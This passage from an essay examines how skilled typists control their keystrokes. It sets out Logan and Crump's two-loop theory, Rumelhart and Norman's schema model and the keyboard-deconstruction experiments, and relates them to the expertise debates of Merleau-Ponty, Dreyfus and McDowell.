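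Small changes to the keyboard might help distinguish between these possibilities. If every key were a tenth closer to its neighbours, fixed movements would land in slightly wrong places, whereas someone with a map, or with the organist's feel for the whole instrument, might adjust to the new scale after a few words. Swapping two letters would instead change the layout without changing the scale. But typists can feel the edges of the keys and may correct small errors within a few keystrokes, so the experimenters would need to look closely at the first few words.

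### Keys and limbs

Merleau-Ponty says that the typist knows where the letters are "as we know where one of our limbs is". The comparison is partly right, because a typist reaches for the N without looking for it, as anyone does for their own knee. But people can also say where their limbs are without moving them. Someone lying in the dark can easily say whether their left hand is above or below their left knee. The typists who could only imagine the keyboard struggled with similar questions about the keys, while a separate group who had just typed the letters did much better.

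In this respect typists resemble Schneider, who couldn't describe the position of his outstretched arm until he had swung it about. A typist's knowledge of the keyboard is therefore narrower than a healthy person's knowledge of their own body. People can normally both reach for their limbs and say where they are, but a typist who has incorporated the space of the keyboard may have gained only the ability to reach for the keys. The recall tests didn't test the body schema, so they can't show whether gaining only that ability deserves to be called incorporation.

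The tests also don't establish what typists experience while typing. They concern only one of the four senses of transparency, "unreportable", and a typist who watches the keys closely all day might still do badly on a blank keyboard. Kelly mentions the reverse case, in which he sometimes seems to remember reaching for a doorknob even though he wasn't aware of doing it at the time.

To learn what typists notice, researchers have to ask them. Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, asked people to estimate how much attention they paid to various things while typing. Trained ten-finger typists reported paying less attention to the keyboard and their fingers than people who typed in their own style, and more to the screen and the text they were copying. This fits the claim that typists can stop paying attention to the keyboard,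 but it also suggests that some people still watch the keys after years of everyday typing.

The two groups did not differ in how much attention they reported paying to touch and to the feel of their own movements, but the ten-finger typists said they relied on these more to notice mistakes. Rieger and Bart suggest that typists process touch largely outside conscious control as long as nothing goes wrong. These estimates are weak evidence, because the typists had to judge how much attention they usually pay to things they may hardly notice. Still, they are about attention, which tests with a blank keyboard cannot measure.

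A memory test can't settle Merleau-Ponty's claim that a typist doesn't need to spell out each word. A typist may be unable to say where the N is and still choose it separately each time, as someone copying a serial number does. To test the claim, experimenters have to measure how quickly one keystroke follows another and observe what typists do when the wrong letter appears.

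## How control is divided in skilled typing

At 80 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, a typist presses a key about every 150 milliseconds. That leaves very little time to choose each letter, find its key and check the result. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, two of the psychologists who tested typists' knowledge of the layout, think typists manage this because one process handles words and another handles keystrokes. The first has hardly any information about how the second works.

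### A loop inside a loop

Logan and Crump (2011), in *Hierarchical control of cognitive processes*, build their theory from feedback cycles, a unit that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed in 1960. Each cycle tests whether things are as they should be, operates on them if they aren't, tests again, and ends when the test succeeds.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram used hammering as their example. A carpenter tests whether the nail is flush with the board, strikes it if it still sticks up, and tests again. Each strike contains smaller cycles of the same kind, one for lifting the hammer until it is high enough and another for bringing it down. A larger cycle doesn't need to include the details of the smaller ones inside it.

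The theory of typing has one cycle inside another:

| | Outer loop | Inner loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts from | Something to say, or a text to copy | One word |
| Produces | Words, one after another | Keystrokes |
| Checks | The letters on the screen | The feel of the fingers and the keys |

The outer loop depends on the ordinary processes by which people understand and produce language, so most of it develops long before a person learns to type. People acquire the inner loop by learning to type. Logan and Crump hold that the outer loop has no access to which finger goes to which key, which is how they explain why skilled typists do so badly when asked where the letters are.

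### Typing "swim"

Suppose the tenant's boiler has started to leak, and the letter to the landlord now complains that the kitchen floor is wet enough to swim in. According to the two-loop theory, the word "swim" gets from the tenant's intention to the screen as follows:

1. The outer loop puts the sentence together and reaches "swim", which is not yet on the screen.
2. It passes the whole word to the inner loop, without any instructions about fingers.
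3. The inner loop turns the word into four keystrokes. On a standard keyboard, a trained typist uses the left ring finger for the S and again for the W, the right middle finger for the I, and the right index finger for the M.
4. As the fingers go down, the inner loop compares how the movements feel with how they should feel.
5. The outer loop compares the screen with the intended word. If "swim" is there, it goes on to "in". If "swin" is there, it can start a correction.

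Both loops could catch this last error, but from different evidence. The inner loop could detect that the index finger had landed too far to the left, while the outer loop could detect only the N on the screen. These two kinds of evidence normally agree, so to test whether there are really two checks, an experimenter has to make the evidence conflict.

The hammer is a misleading model for the inner loop in one way, because a carpenter has to finish lifting before striking, but typists begin one keystroke before finishing another. *Studies of Typing from the LNR Typing Research Group* (Gentner, Grudin and colleagues, 1982) reports that the group filmed a skilled typist at 100 frames a second, with a mirror above the keys to show the fingers from two angles in every frame. Several fingers were moving toward different keys at once. So if the inner loop tests each keystroke, it cannot be waiting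 for the result before it starts the next one.

### How four keys come out in order

If movements overlap so that all four keystrokes of "swim" are active together, something has to make the S come out first. Two members of the same group, David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, wrote a computer simulation that produces the right order without a clock or a list of times. They published it in full in 1982, nearly thirty years before the two-loop theory, which adopts its main idea, that a word activates its keystrokes in parallel.

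Rumelhart and Norman (1981), in *An Activation-Trigger-Schema Model for the Simulation of Skilled Typing*, model typing with units called schemata, one for each word and one for each key press. Each schema has a level of activation. When a word's schema becomes active, it activates the schemata for all its letters, and each letter's schema inhibits the schemata of the letters that come after it.

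Suppose the word gives each letter an activation of 1, and each untyped letter lowers the activation of every letter after it by 0.2. At the start, S has 1, W has 0.8, I has 0.6 and M has 0.4. Once the typist has pressed the S, its schema stops inhibiting the others, so W rises to 1, I to 0.8 and M to 0.6. The next letter to type is always the most active one, even though the model doesn't number the letters.

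Meanwhile, every active schema pushes its finger and hand towards its own key with a force proportional to its activation. The right index finger is already drifting towards the M while the left ring finger is pressing the S. These pushes can conflict, such as when S and W need the same finger, and the sum of the forces determines where the hands settle. The model launches a keystroke when its schema is the most active and the finger is close enough to the key.

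The activation levels also fluctuate at random, which causes the errors. If a fluctuation lifts I above W just after the S, the tenant types "siwm". That slip is more likely than most because the right middle finger has been free to get into position while the left ring finger was busy. The model therefore predicts that transpositions mostly involve letters typed by different hands. In the simulation 76% of them did, about the same proportion as for the typist Rumelhart and Norman studied.

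Another slip, typing "bokk" for "book", had more influence on the design of the model. The typist doubles a letter, as intended, but doubles the wrong one. Rumelhart and Norman infer that doubling is a separate instruction, only loosely attached to the letter. They also infer that each key has just one schema, because a typist with two O schemata for "book" would not need an instruction to double. "Thses" for "these" suggests something similar about alternating letters. The research group collected many such errors by asking colleagues to forward their computer mail with the typing mistakes left in.

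Rumelhart and Norman tested the model on a text of slightly over 2,000 words. Its times for the 66 most common letter pairs correlated at about 0.86 with the average times of six typists. The model also reproduced a tendency for a long interval to precede a short one. In the model, this happens because a finger has more time to approach its key when the previous keystroke is late, so the pattern is not necessarily a sign of an internal metronome.

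Rumelhart and Norman set the model's random fluctuations high enough to produce an error about every 30 keystrokes, while the human typist transposed letters only about once in 1,800. The model's pattern of errors was similar to the typist's, but we don't know whether it would have stayed similar at a realistic rate. Rumelhart and Norman say that the model is "clearly inadequate or wrong in some of its features".

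Two other members of the group soon identified likely candidates. Grudin and Larochelle (1982) argue that typists have units for common sequences as well as for single key presses, and that these more complex units are more than links between simpler ones. Grudin (1982) examined the timing of transpositions and found that when typists swap two letters, they largely keep the rhythm of the correctly typed word. This is hard to reconcile with Rumelhart and Norman's model, in which the timing comes from the movements of particular fingers, so a different order of fingers should usually produce a different rhythm. The finding suggests that typists have some central control over the timing of a word or part of one.

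### Words as the unit

The two-loop theory depends on typists handling words differently from other strings of letters. If they typed "swim" just as they type "wmsi", there would be no reason to think that one process passes words to another.

The oldest evidence comes from scrambled text. In 1968, Shaffer and Hardwick showed that typing slows as the text departs from ordinary words and approaches random letters. More recently, in *Pushing typists back on the learning curve*, Yamaguchi and Logan scrambled the letters within words so that typists could not treat them as units. To find out whether people group letters when reading them and when holding them in memory, they made the text harder to read in one experiment and gave typists something else to remember in another. An ordinary word takes up about one place in memory, while a scrambled word takes up several.

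Typists might type scrambled text more slowly even if whole words didn't matter, because scrambling also removes familiar pairs of letters, such as "sw", and makes each letter harder to predict. Crump, Lai and Brosowsky (2019), in *Instance theory predicts information theory*, found that the predictability of letters explains a large part of how long typists take to type them. A U almost always follows a Q, for instance, but a new word could begin with almost any letter. Typists were slower on the first letter of a word than its unpredictability could explain, however, as would be expected if the inner loop has to receive a word before it can start.

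Crump and Logan tried to separate the effect of seeing a word from the effect of seeing its letters. They showed typists a string and then asked them to type a single letter. Typists were quicker to type any letter of a word they had just seen, such as "swim", but if the string wasn't a word, they were quicker only for its first letter. Seeing a later letter was therefore not enough to prepare its keystroke unless the letter was part of a word. This is better evidence than the scrambled text, but some of the advantage might come from reading rather than typing, because letters are easier to recognize in words than in nonsense.

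Effects that depend on which hand types a word are harder to attribute to reading, because a word's appearance doesn't indicate which hand that is. Logan showed typists words to the left or right of where they were looking. They began typing sooner when the word was on the same side as the hand that would type it. He and two colleagues later recorded electrical activity over the brain that is stronger on one side when a person prepares to move the opposite hand. The difference between the sides was greater before words typed by the left hand alone, such as "stew", than before words that need both hands, such as "swim". The right hand's letters in "swim" must therefore have had some influence before the left hand pressed the S. Yamaguchi and Logan cite this as evidence that typists translate a group of letters into keystrokes in parallel, and think that learning to do this is a major challenge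 in becoming an expert.

The electrical recordings show that several keystrokes become active together. The group could be a whole short word, a syllable or one of Grudin and Larochelle's common sequences. Typists tend to slow down in the middle of longer words, often at a boundary between syllables. A typist may well pass a word like "uncomfortable" in pieces to the process that controls the keystrokes.

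The theory also applies to copying a serial number from a router. There is no word to pass to the inner loop, so the outer loop has to supply "7", then "K", then "2", and typing becomes slow. But the outer loop still handles characters, and the typist can pay as little attention to using the right middle finger for "K" as when typing a sentence.

### Typing with one hand's letters

Touch typists can get an idea of Logan and Crump's best-known experiment by typing only the left-hand letters of each word, so that "swim" becomes "sw" and "boiler" becomes "ber". Most people find this surprisingly unpleasant.

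In *The left hand doesn't know what the right hand is doing* (2009), Logan and Crump report that typing only one hand's letters cut skilled typists' speed from 80 words a minute to 14 and raised the share of words containing an error from 6% to 33%. The missing letters can't fully explain the drop in speed, because even if the measure counted only the letters people typed, leaving out half of them should have reduced it to about 40 words a minute.

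The difficulty evidently comes from having to work out which hand a letter belongs to, rather than from skipping letters. Logan and Crump tested this by using colour to show typists which letters to type. The letters were the same as before, so the typists had to skip just as many, but this did not disrupt their typing.

Logan and Crump explain this by proposing that the outer loop has no information about hands. To follow the instruction, the typist has to slow the inner loop a great deal in order to monitor what it is about to do and stop it when the wrong hand starts to move. Typing was worse even for words typed entirely with the permitted hand. A typist told to use only the left hand could type all of "stew" but still had to check which hand was about to move.

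These results don't establish that paying attention to the hands disrupts typing. A typist who doesn't know which hand types the C has to work it out, perhaps by imagining the movement, and that alone takes time. The colours removed the need both to know which hand typed a letter and to watch the hands. A better control would print above each letter the hand that types it, so that typists had the information but still had to think in terms of hands. If they were still slow, attention would be the more likely cause.

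The difference between the two explanations matters less for the two-loop theory, because both imply that information about hands is not available at the level where typists decide what to type. It matters more for the wider claim that experts do worse when they think about their movements, because slow recall of a forgotten fact differs from a skill breaking down under scrutiny.

### Taking the keyboard apart

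If typists had a complete set of movements stored in their heads, they might be able to type on any surface with the right letters in the right places. Crump and Logan (2010), in *Warning: This keyboard will deconstruct*, tested this by removing the plastic keys of an ordinary keyboard to expose the small rubber buttons underneath, then removing the buttons to leave a flat panel. They also used a laser to project the image of a keyboard onto a desk.

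| Keyboard | Words a minute | Share of normal speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 76 | 100% |
| Rubber buttons | 52 | 68% |
| Flat panel | 30 | 39% |
| Laser projection | 43 | 57% |

The letters were in their usual places on all of these keyboards. Averaged over the three unusual ones, the time to the first keystroke of a word rose by 37%, while the time between keystrokes rose by 120%. This is the pattern to expect if the feel of the keys is most useful once the hands are moving, because a typist has a moment to look down and line up a finger before the first keystroke but not in the middle of a word.

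People typed 13 words a minute faster on the projection than on the flat panel, although neither has edges to feel, so the missing edges can't fully explain the ranking. Something else must have contributed, such as how hard a finger had to press before the letter registered. The typists also had years of practice with ordinary keys and very little with the other keyboards. Some of the lost speed would probably return after a few weeks of training, as they learned to use whatever information a flat surface provides.

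Still, these typists could type 76 words a minute, and smooth surfaces cut their speed roughly in half. They had been relying on the ridges, edges and springiness of the keys to control their typing, even though ordinary typists rarely think about these features.

A transparent tool is therefore still part of the activity. On the two-loop theory, typists don't attend to the feel of the keys because the inner loop handles it, and it would be of little use to the outer loop, which has no information about fingers. This fits what Rieger and Bart's ten-finger typists reported about touch. It also fits Polanyi's distinction between relying on a sensation and attending to it, although he would add that typists have a subsidiary awareness of the keys, and a speed test can't measure that awareness.

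The word level seems to survive the loss. Yamaguchi and Logan also had typists use a laser keyboard, and found that a word took up no more room in memory than it did on a normal keyboard. The tenant at a laser keyboard would still think "swim", but their fingers would keep landing in the wrong places. As mistakes accumulated on the screen, the tenant would start looking at the keys, and the keyboard would become conspicuous in Heidegger's sense.

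### Altering the screen

In *Cognitive illusions of authorship reveal hierarchical error detection in skilled typists* (2010), Logan and Crump had typists type words that appeared one at a time. The computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. After each word, the typists reported whether they had typed it correctly.

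The typists mostly believed the screen. They accepted the corrected words as their own correct typing and took the blame for mistakes the computer had inserted. But their fingers slowed down briefly after their own errors, as is normal for typists, even when the computer had corrected those errors, and did not slow down after the inserted ones.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Typist's usual report | Slower afterwards? |
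| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | No |
| Error | Error | Error | Yes |
| Error | Correct word | Correct | Yes |
| Correct word | Error | Error | No |

The bottom two rows are evidence that typists check for errors in two ways. If a single process detected errors, relying on either the screen or the keystrokes, the typists' reports should have agreed with their slowing. Logan and Crump conclude that the outer loop checks the screen and the inner loop checks the keystrokes. In another version of the experiment, they told typists that the computer might insert or correct errors. The typists could then identify many of the inserted errors, but they still tended to take credit for correct typing when the computer had fixed their mistakes.

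One objection to this conclusion is that the slowing might not be a sign of detection. A finger that has just hit the wrong key may take longer to reach the next one because it starts from the wrong place, whether or not any process has registered a mistake. An inserted error leaves the fingers where they should be, so typing doesn't slow down. This would explain the same pattern with only one check. The explanation works better for clumsy movements than for a slip like "siwm", in which each finger goes to its proper key at the wrong time.

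The other doubt is whether the typists' reports reflect what they noticed while typing, since they gave them after finishing the word, with the screen in front of them. A typist might feel a finger slip, see the correct word a moment later, and decide that the feeling had been wrong. That typist would have noticed the error before dismissing it, whereas another might never have noticed it. Asking typists to press a pedal when they felt a slip might distinguish the two cases, though it would also give them a reason to attend to their fingers.

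Logan's group has since found some support for this division of control. When they stopped letters from appearing on the screen, typists reported their errors less accurately but slowed just as much after making them. In the same research, however, typists left longer intervals between keystrokes when a box covered their hands. Even skilled typists apparently benefit from seeing their hands, which should matter very little under a strict version of the theory.

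Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction without consciousness in complex tasks*, extended the idea from noticing errors to repairing them. They collected nearly 15,000 errors from 145 people who typed words they heard, and they argue that people repaired some of these errors without being aware of it. If so, a typist can type "swin", replace the N with an M, and believe they typed the word correctly the first time. This goes beyond the slowing that Logan and Crump measured, because a repair is directed at the correct word. It suggests either that the inner loop does more than Logan and Crump thought or that some comparison with the intended word happens without the typist's knowledge.

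### Rivals to the two loops

Yamaguchi and Logan trace the idea that skills have levels to Bryan and Harter's 1899 work on telegraph operators, but they acknowledge that it is still controversial. The main alternative comes from neural networks that learn sequences. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next item in a series from the current item and a copy of their own previous state. In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut used a similar network to simulate someone making coffee or tea, a task that seems to consist of subtasks such as adding sugar. The network learned the task without separate units for the subtasks. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice replied in 2006 with a defence of models that have such units.

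A network of this kind could presumably learn to produce S, W, I and M in order without a schema for "swim" or for any of its letters. It would also account for the influence of letter frequency, which it would learn from its training text. But a network that only produces sequences doesn't explain why a typist's report follows the screen while the fingers follow the keystrokes. Explaining that would require a second process that reads the screen, and the result would begin to look like two loops. The networks are therefore a stronger rival to Rumelhart and Norman's account of serial order than to the division between the loops.

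Logan himself has since replaced that account of serial order. In the theory he proposed in 2018, the typist retrieves each letter from memory by using what has come before as a cue. The cue, which he calls the context, changes after every letter:

cₙ₊₁ = βrₙ + ρcₙ

Here cₙ is the present context, rₙ is the letter the typist has just retrieved, and β and ρ set how much the new letter counts compared with everything before it. For "swim", the context at first contains only the word, which matches the stored context in which the next letter is S. Adding the S produces a new context that best matches the one for W, and so on to the end of the word. The contexts for neighbouring letters are similar, so retrieval errors tend to produce a letter from nearby in the word.

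In this theory the letters come out one at a time, each depending on the last, while in Rumelhart and Norman's model they compete from the start. The theory can account for "book" without a special instruction to double the "o", because the context after "b" differs from the context after "bo". Without that instruction, however, it needs another explanation for the error "bokk".

Logan (2021), in *Serial order in perception, memory, and action*, had the same people report strings of letters they had just seen, recall them from memory, and type them. The errors in the three tasks had similar patterns, and one version of the theory fitted most of them. If this is right, typists may put keystrokes in order using a general ability to remember what comes next, and the inner loop's special knowledge would be how to move a finger to a key.

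Choosing a key and striking it may be separate processes. Snyder (2018), in *Deconstruction Skilled Typing Performance*, investigates whether typists do them in two stages or one. Snyder makes the choice harder, then the movement, then both together. If there are two stages and one follows the other, the combined delay should equal the sum of the separate delays. If a single stage does both jobs, the combined delay may be larger or smaller than that sum.

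Logan and Crump's claim that the loops are closed off from each other is also open to question. In an earlier paper, *Twisting fingers* (2018), Pinet and Nozari argued that activation flows back from letters to words while people type. If so, typing still has distinct levels, but they influence each other in both directions, though this would not make typists any better at saying which finger presses the C.

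### Words without spelling, and schemata without thought

The two-loop theory resembles Merleau-Ponty's account of typing in that the outer loop, like his practised copy typist, doesn't spell out "swim". In 1975, the psychologist Henry Shaffer found a typist who could copy a text at nearly full speed while reciting nursery rhymes. A direct route from seeing the words to typing them, without saying them silently, would explain this well, though Shaffer tested only one person.

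Rumelhart and Norman's model conflicts with Merleau-Ponty's account of what happens between the word and the movement. It contains almost exactly the chain of representations, from letter to movement, that he dismissed as mythology. The schema for "swim" activates a schema for the M, which specifies the key's position in coordinates centred on the keyboard. These coordinates don't depend on the typist, so they belong to what Merleau-Ponty called objective space.

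His account of habit conflicts in part with the psychologists' two-loop account. He objected to separating a person's goals from a mechanism that carries them out, and the two-loop account makes much the same separation. He meant his account to replace explanations of this kind, and would not have accepted them as descriptions of another level. His remarks about what a typist has to think of are still compatible with schemata that nobody thinks of, because he was describing the typist's experience, which includes a word and a movement but not the schemata, while the psychologists are describing mechanisms.

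A more promising reconciliation depends on what counts as a "representation". In the model, a keypress schema only pushes a finger towards a place and launches a keystroke when the finger gets there. It doesn't depict or describe the key. One could call it a readiness to move, which is close to what Merleau-Ponty meant by motor intentionality. He could accept such a readiness and still deny that the typist consults a description of the keyboard. However, this makes the dispute partly about terminology, because many psychologists would call anything that specifies a target a representation.

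The findings from stripped keyboards also support Merleau-Ponty's view. Crump and Logan take them to show that expert knowledge of typing emerges partly in the physical interaction with the keys and is not a finished plan in the head. A movement that depends this much on the object is not simply the execution of a stored representation, which his example of the organist was also meant to show.

The errors are harder for him to explain. If the look of "book" prompted one familiar movement of the hands, a slip might blur the movement or cut it short, but it would not neatly double the wrong letter. "Bokk" makes sense only if the letters and the doubling are separate items, so that the doubling can be applied to the wrong letter. Gentner and colleagues also describe errors in which a typist uses the correct finger in the correct row but on the wrong hand, such as typing "lwim" for "swim". This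 suggests that hand and finger are separate items as well.

Merleau-Ponty's warning about patients' deficits has less force against evidence from typists' slips, though he might extend it to any attempt to reconstruct a skill from its failures. Competent typists make these ordinary slips in the same sentences as thousands of correct keystrokes. It would be strange if they used separate letters and fingers only when they made mistakes.

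So he seems to have been right about what a typist has to think about, but wrong to infer that nothing corresponding to single letters and movements guides the hands. A tenant who types "swim" chooses the word, or perhaps just the complaint, and does not explicitly decide to press the M. But the tenant's nervous system still selects the M, sends a finger to it and registers whether the finger arrived.

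## Whether experts think about what their hands are doing

According to the two-loop theory, skilled typists decide on words and leave the keystrokes to a process they can't inspect. Beginners don't have this process yet and must find each key deliberately. Philosophers disagree about whether people stop thinking deliberately about what they are doing as they become experts. Dreyfus holds that they do, and that starting again would spoil their performance, while others think that many experts never stop.

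### Turning letters into words

In psychology, a chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one. Comparing beginners with experts is a poor way to study how typists form chunks. Most people learn to type as children, so beginners would differ from skilled adults in far more than typing. This is partly why Yamaguchi and Logan had skilled adults type scrambled words, which take away part of their skill.

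In one experiment, white slashes across the letters made them harder to read. When typists copied ordinary words, the slashes delayed the first keystroke but had little effect on later ones, which suggests that typists read the whole word before they started typing. With scrambled words, the slashes also added about 9 milliseconds to the time between keystrokes, so typists were apparently still reading as they typed. In the memory experiment, typists had to remember five digits while typing. They got the digits wrong on 11% of trials when typing three scrambled letters and on 27% when typing five. With real words, the error rate rose only from 6% for three letters to 9% for five.

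New chunks can form quickly. Yamaguchi and Logan later had people type the same nonsense string six times in a row while remembering digits. The string came to take up less memory, and the benefit lasted through a long block of other strings. No chunk formed when other strings came between the repetitions. But without digits to remember, typists learned better with long gaps between repetitions than with short ones. Yamaguchi and Logan propose that people form a chunk when they have the string in mind from both the current trial and an earlier one, which they have either held on to or recalled. If so, typists need spare memory to form chunks, even though the chunks later reduce the memory that typing takes up, and this is a good reason for beginners to think about what they are typing.

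Typists also have to connect letters with keys. In further experiments, Yamaguchi and Logan moved a single key, such as the R, and hid the labels. Typists were slower to press the R, and the move also disrupted their planning of the other keystrokes in words that contained an R. When they practised the new position, their learning depended on the letters before and after the R in the practice words, so they had evidently learned more than where the key was.

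### Beginners and unorthodox typists

Van den Bergh, Schmittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Tracing the Development of Typewriting Skills in an Adaptive E-Learning Environment*, analysed more than a million keystrokes by 62 children, all beginners, on an online typing course. The children practised only the eight keys on which a typist's fingers rest. As they practised, their average time between keystrokes fell from 885 milliseconds to 219. At first, they were much quicker to press the same key again than to find a different one, but this difference shrank as they learned the keys. They were initially no faster on words than on nonsense strings, but later became slightly faster on words.

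Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude from this that the inner loop seems to finish developing before the outer loop. By "outer loop" they must mean the connection between words and keystrokes, since twelve-year-olds already know the words. Part of their evidence is that about half the children stopped getting faster at repeated keys, while hardly any stopped getting faster at anything else. But pressing the same key twice requires almost no knowledge of the keyboard, so these children may have reached the limit of how fast a finger can tap. The order is plausible, because a child who can't find the keys can hardly type whole words fluently, but the case for it is not strong.

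Learners may go through a stage between typing letter by letter and typing whole words. Ashitaka and Shimada (2014), in *Acquisition process of typing skill using hierarchical materials in the Japanese language*, trained twelve students who couldn't touch-type to enter eight short words on a keyboard with eight letters. Each word had two Japanese characters and took four keystrokes. The timing suggested that by the end of an hour the students were typing each character, rather than the whole word, as a unit. All of them could also recall the layout afterwards. This fits the Dvorak experiment, in which people also learned a layout quickly, although eight keys are much easier to remember than 26.

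Many people never adopt the standard method, but *How We Type* (2016) points out that earlier research used trained typists, mostly on typewriters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* describes a 2016 experiment in which Logan, Ulrich and Lindsey compared 24 standard typists with 24 who used their own methods despite some formal training. The standard typists averaged 80 words a minute and the others 66. When the researchers covered the letters with stickers, and then the whole keyboard with a box, the nonstandard typists got progressively worse. They evidently relied more on looking at the keys, yet they were no better than the standard typists at recalling where the letters were.

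Logan and colleagues suggest that both groups can type without thinking about letters, keys and movements. Poor recall is weak evidence for this, because people can think about something and still forget it. But the experiment does help to separate two senses of transparency, not attending to the keyboard and not deciding on each keystroke. A typist who watches the keys is still attending to the keyboard, but at 66 words a minute has less than 200 milliseconds for each keystroke, which is hardly long enough to make a separate decision about every one.

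### Sudnow at the piano

David Sudnow, an American sociologist, learned to improvise jazz as an adult and described the process in *Ways of the Hand* (1978). He could already play tunes when his teacher told him to go home and improvise, an instruction he compared to being told to go home and start speaking French. He began by collecting scales and runs that fitted each chord, then tried to play them as the chords came round. The notes were right but the result didn't sound like jazz, and when he played with other musicians he lunged from one run to the next.

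After years of practice, Sudnow no longer had to look for places to go. His hands found their way over the piano keys, and he described this as singing with his fingers. His description is close to what Merleau-Ponty says about the organist, which probably explains why Dreyfus wrote a foreword to the revised edition of Sudnow's book. But Sudnow had read Merleau-Ponty, so his description isn't independent support for the theory.

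Sudnow's account also differs from Dreyfus's picture of expertise. Sudnow says that at first he reached for a whole run and took whatever notes it contained. Only later could he aim at a particular note, knowing how it would sound. His control over single notes therefore grew as his playing became more fluent. A typist seems to go the other way, from aiming at letters to aiming at words.

### From rules to intuition

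Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divide the learning of a skill into five stages, which they illustrate with driving:

1. A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that take experience to recognize, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A competent driver has more cues than anyone could consider, so chooses a plan and attends to whatever matters for it. On a bend, this driver works out that the car is going too fast and then chooses between braking and easing off.
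4. A proficient driver sees immediately that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do.
5. An expert slows down without calculating or comparing alternatives.

Typing fits the first and last stages of this scheme better than the middle. People taught to touch-type start with rules about which finger goes where and later stop consulting them. But learning to type involves little that resembles choosing a plan and worrying that it was the wrong one, which Dreyfus thinks makes competence so stressful.

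Dreyfus's most striking evidence for the last stage comes from chess. He and his brother had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers given to him about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He evidently didn't need much deliberate calculation to play well, though we would need games without the adding to know how much it weakened his play.

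Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, explains how fully absorbed experts could perform without any awareness of themselves. He suggests that the brain compares the current performance with past ones and involves consciousness only when it detects a problem. If experts start attending to what they are doing, even just to notice that it is going well, Dreyfus thinks their performance drops from expertise to competence.

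### Putting with a strange club

In 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr published experiments in which golfers putted balls indoors and then described what they had done. Experienced golfers could say more than novices about how to putt in general, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. When Beilock and Carr gave them an oddly bent and weighted putter, the experienced golfers remembered more. People whose mouse malfunctioned in the herding game also had better recall, so a strange tool seems to make people attend to what they are doing.

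Beilock, Carr and two colleagues tested the effect of attention more directly a year later. Experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to monitor their swing and say "stop" at the end of it than when they had to listen for a tone. In another experiment, footballers dribbled a ball while keeping track of which side of their foot had last touched it. Keeping track made experienced players dribble worse with their right foot, while novices improved. But it also helped the experienced players when they used their weaker left foot.

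These experiments are good evidence for Dreyfus's view, because the same instruction helped or harmed people depending on their skill. But they test attention to one detail that the experimenters chose, and few golfers would choose to think about the exact moment a swing ends. The harm from attending to such a detail doesn't show that all thinking is harmful.

The nearest equivalent for typing is the experiment in which typists could type only one hand's letters. They might have slowed down because they had to hold back the other hand. Snyder and Logan (2013) instead let people type everything and report on their hands afterwards, and monitoring still disrupted their typing. So Dreyfus seems right that watching one's hands can interfere with typing.

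It is less clear that attention returns a typist to an earlier stage. Yamaguchi and Logan think skilled typists are slow on a laser keyboard because they have to monitor every keystroke. But these typists still typed words faster than scrambled letters, and each extra letter in a word delayed the first keystroke no more than on an ordinary keyboard. They were apparently still planning in chunks, which beginners don't have. Yamaguchi and Logan inferred the monitoring from the timing, but if they are right, attention can slow experts without undoing what they have learned.

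### McDowell on knowing what one is doing

The philosopher John McDowell holds that concepts are at work in all human perception and action, including the unreflective kind. In his view, people can use concepts without silently describing what they see. *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2013 book about his debate with Dreyfus, gives the example of a shade of colour that someone has no name for but can still remember and reason about. For McDowell, that is enough to make the experience conceptual. Similarly, he says that a chess master absorbed in a fast game knows what they are doing and could explain why they made a given move.

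Dreyfus at first thought McDowell was describing a mind that stands back from what the body is doing, but later admitted that he had misread him. *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action*, a 2010 article, finds that the two agree that bodily skill and responding to the particular situation matter. They still disagree about whether a person's capacity to think about an action is at work when the person isn't using it.

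Dreyfus calls it a category mistake to suppose that a capacity can pervade an activity when the person isn't exercising it, since people exercise capacities on particular occasions. By this reasoning, someone who can speak French is not using that ability while eating breakfast in silence. McDowell could reply that a tenant typing a letter is using what they know about it, even if they never reflect on it, because that knowledge determines which word comes next and when to stop.

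Dreyfus and McDowell both discuss Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base. Dreyfus blames this on Knoblauch's thinking about his throwing. McDowell thinks it happened because Knoblauch had started trying to perform, as separate actions, movements that are normally just parts of a throw. Dreyfus concedes in a note that this could account for a dramatic collapse, but maintains that milder kinds of monitoring also break an expert's flow. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Barbara Montero points out that Knoblauch never said that thinking was the problem.

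McDowell's claim that experts know what they are doing is most convincing when they describe it in fairly general terms. Knoblauch could always have said that he was trying to get a runner out. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that such answers leave out the fine sensitivities that explain why an expert acted in precisely that way at that moment, and that more detailed answers may be reconstructions. Many cricket batsmen, for example, have been sure that they keep their eye on the ball, but researchers have found that they don't. Bergamin (2016), in *In the Beginning was the Word*, defends a view like Dreyfus's by arguing that the content of practical experience must be translated before a person can think about it. That would explain the batsmen's mistake, although a mistranslated experience is still what their report is about.

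Dreyfus claims that absorbed experts lose all sense of themselves. He takes this from Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that when he ran after a streetcar there was no "I". But in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, Dan Zahavi disputes the support that Dreyfus claims from earlier phenomenologists. Zahavi finds in both Sartre and Heidegger an implicit self-awareness that comes before any reflection. The claim also seems to conflict with Dreyfus's own view that absorbed coping is still mine because I can break it off. It is hard to see how I could do that without some idea that I was the one doing it.

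### Dancers who think

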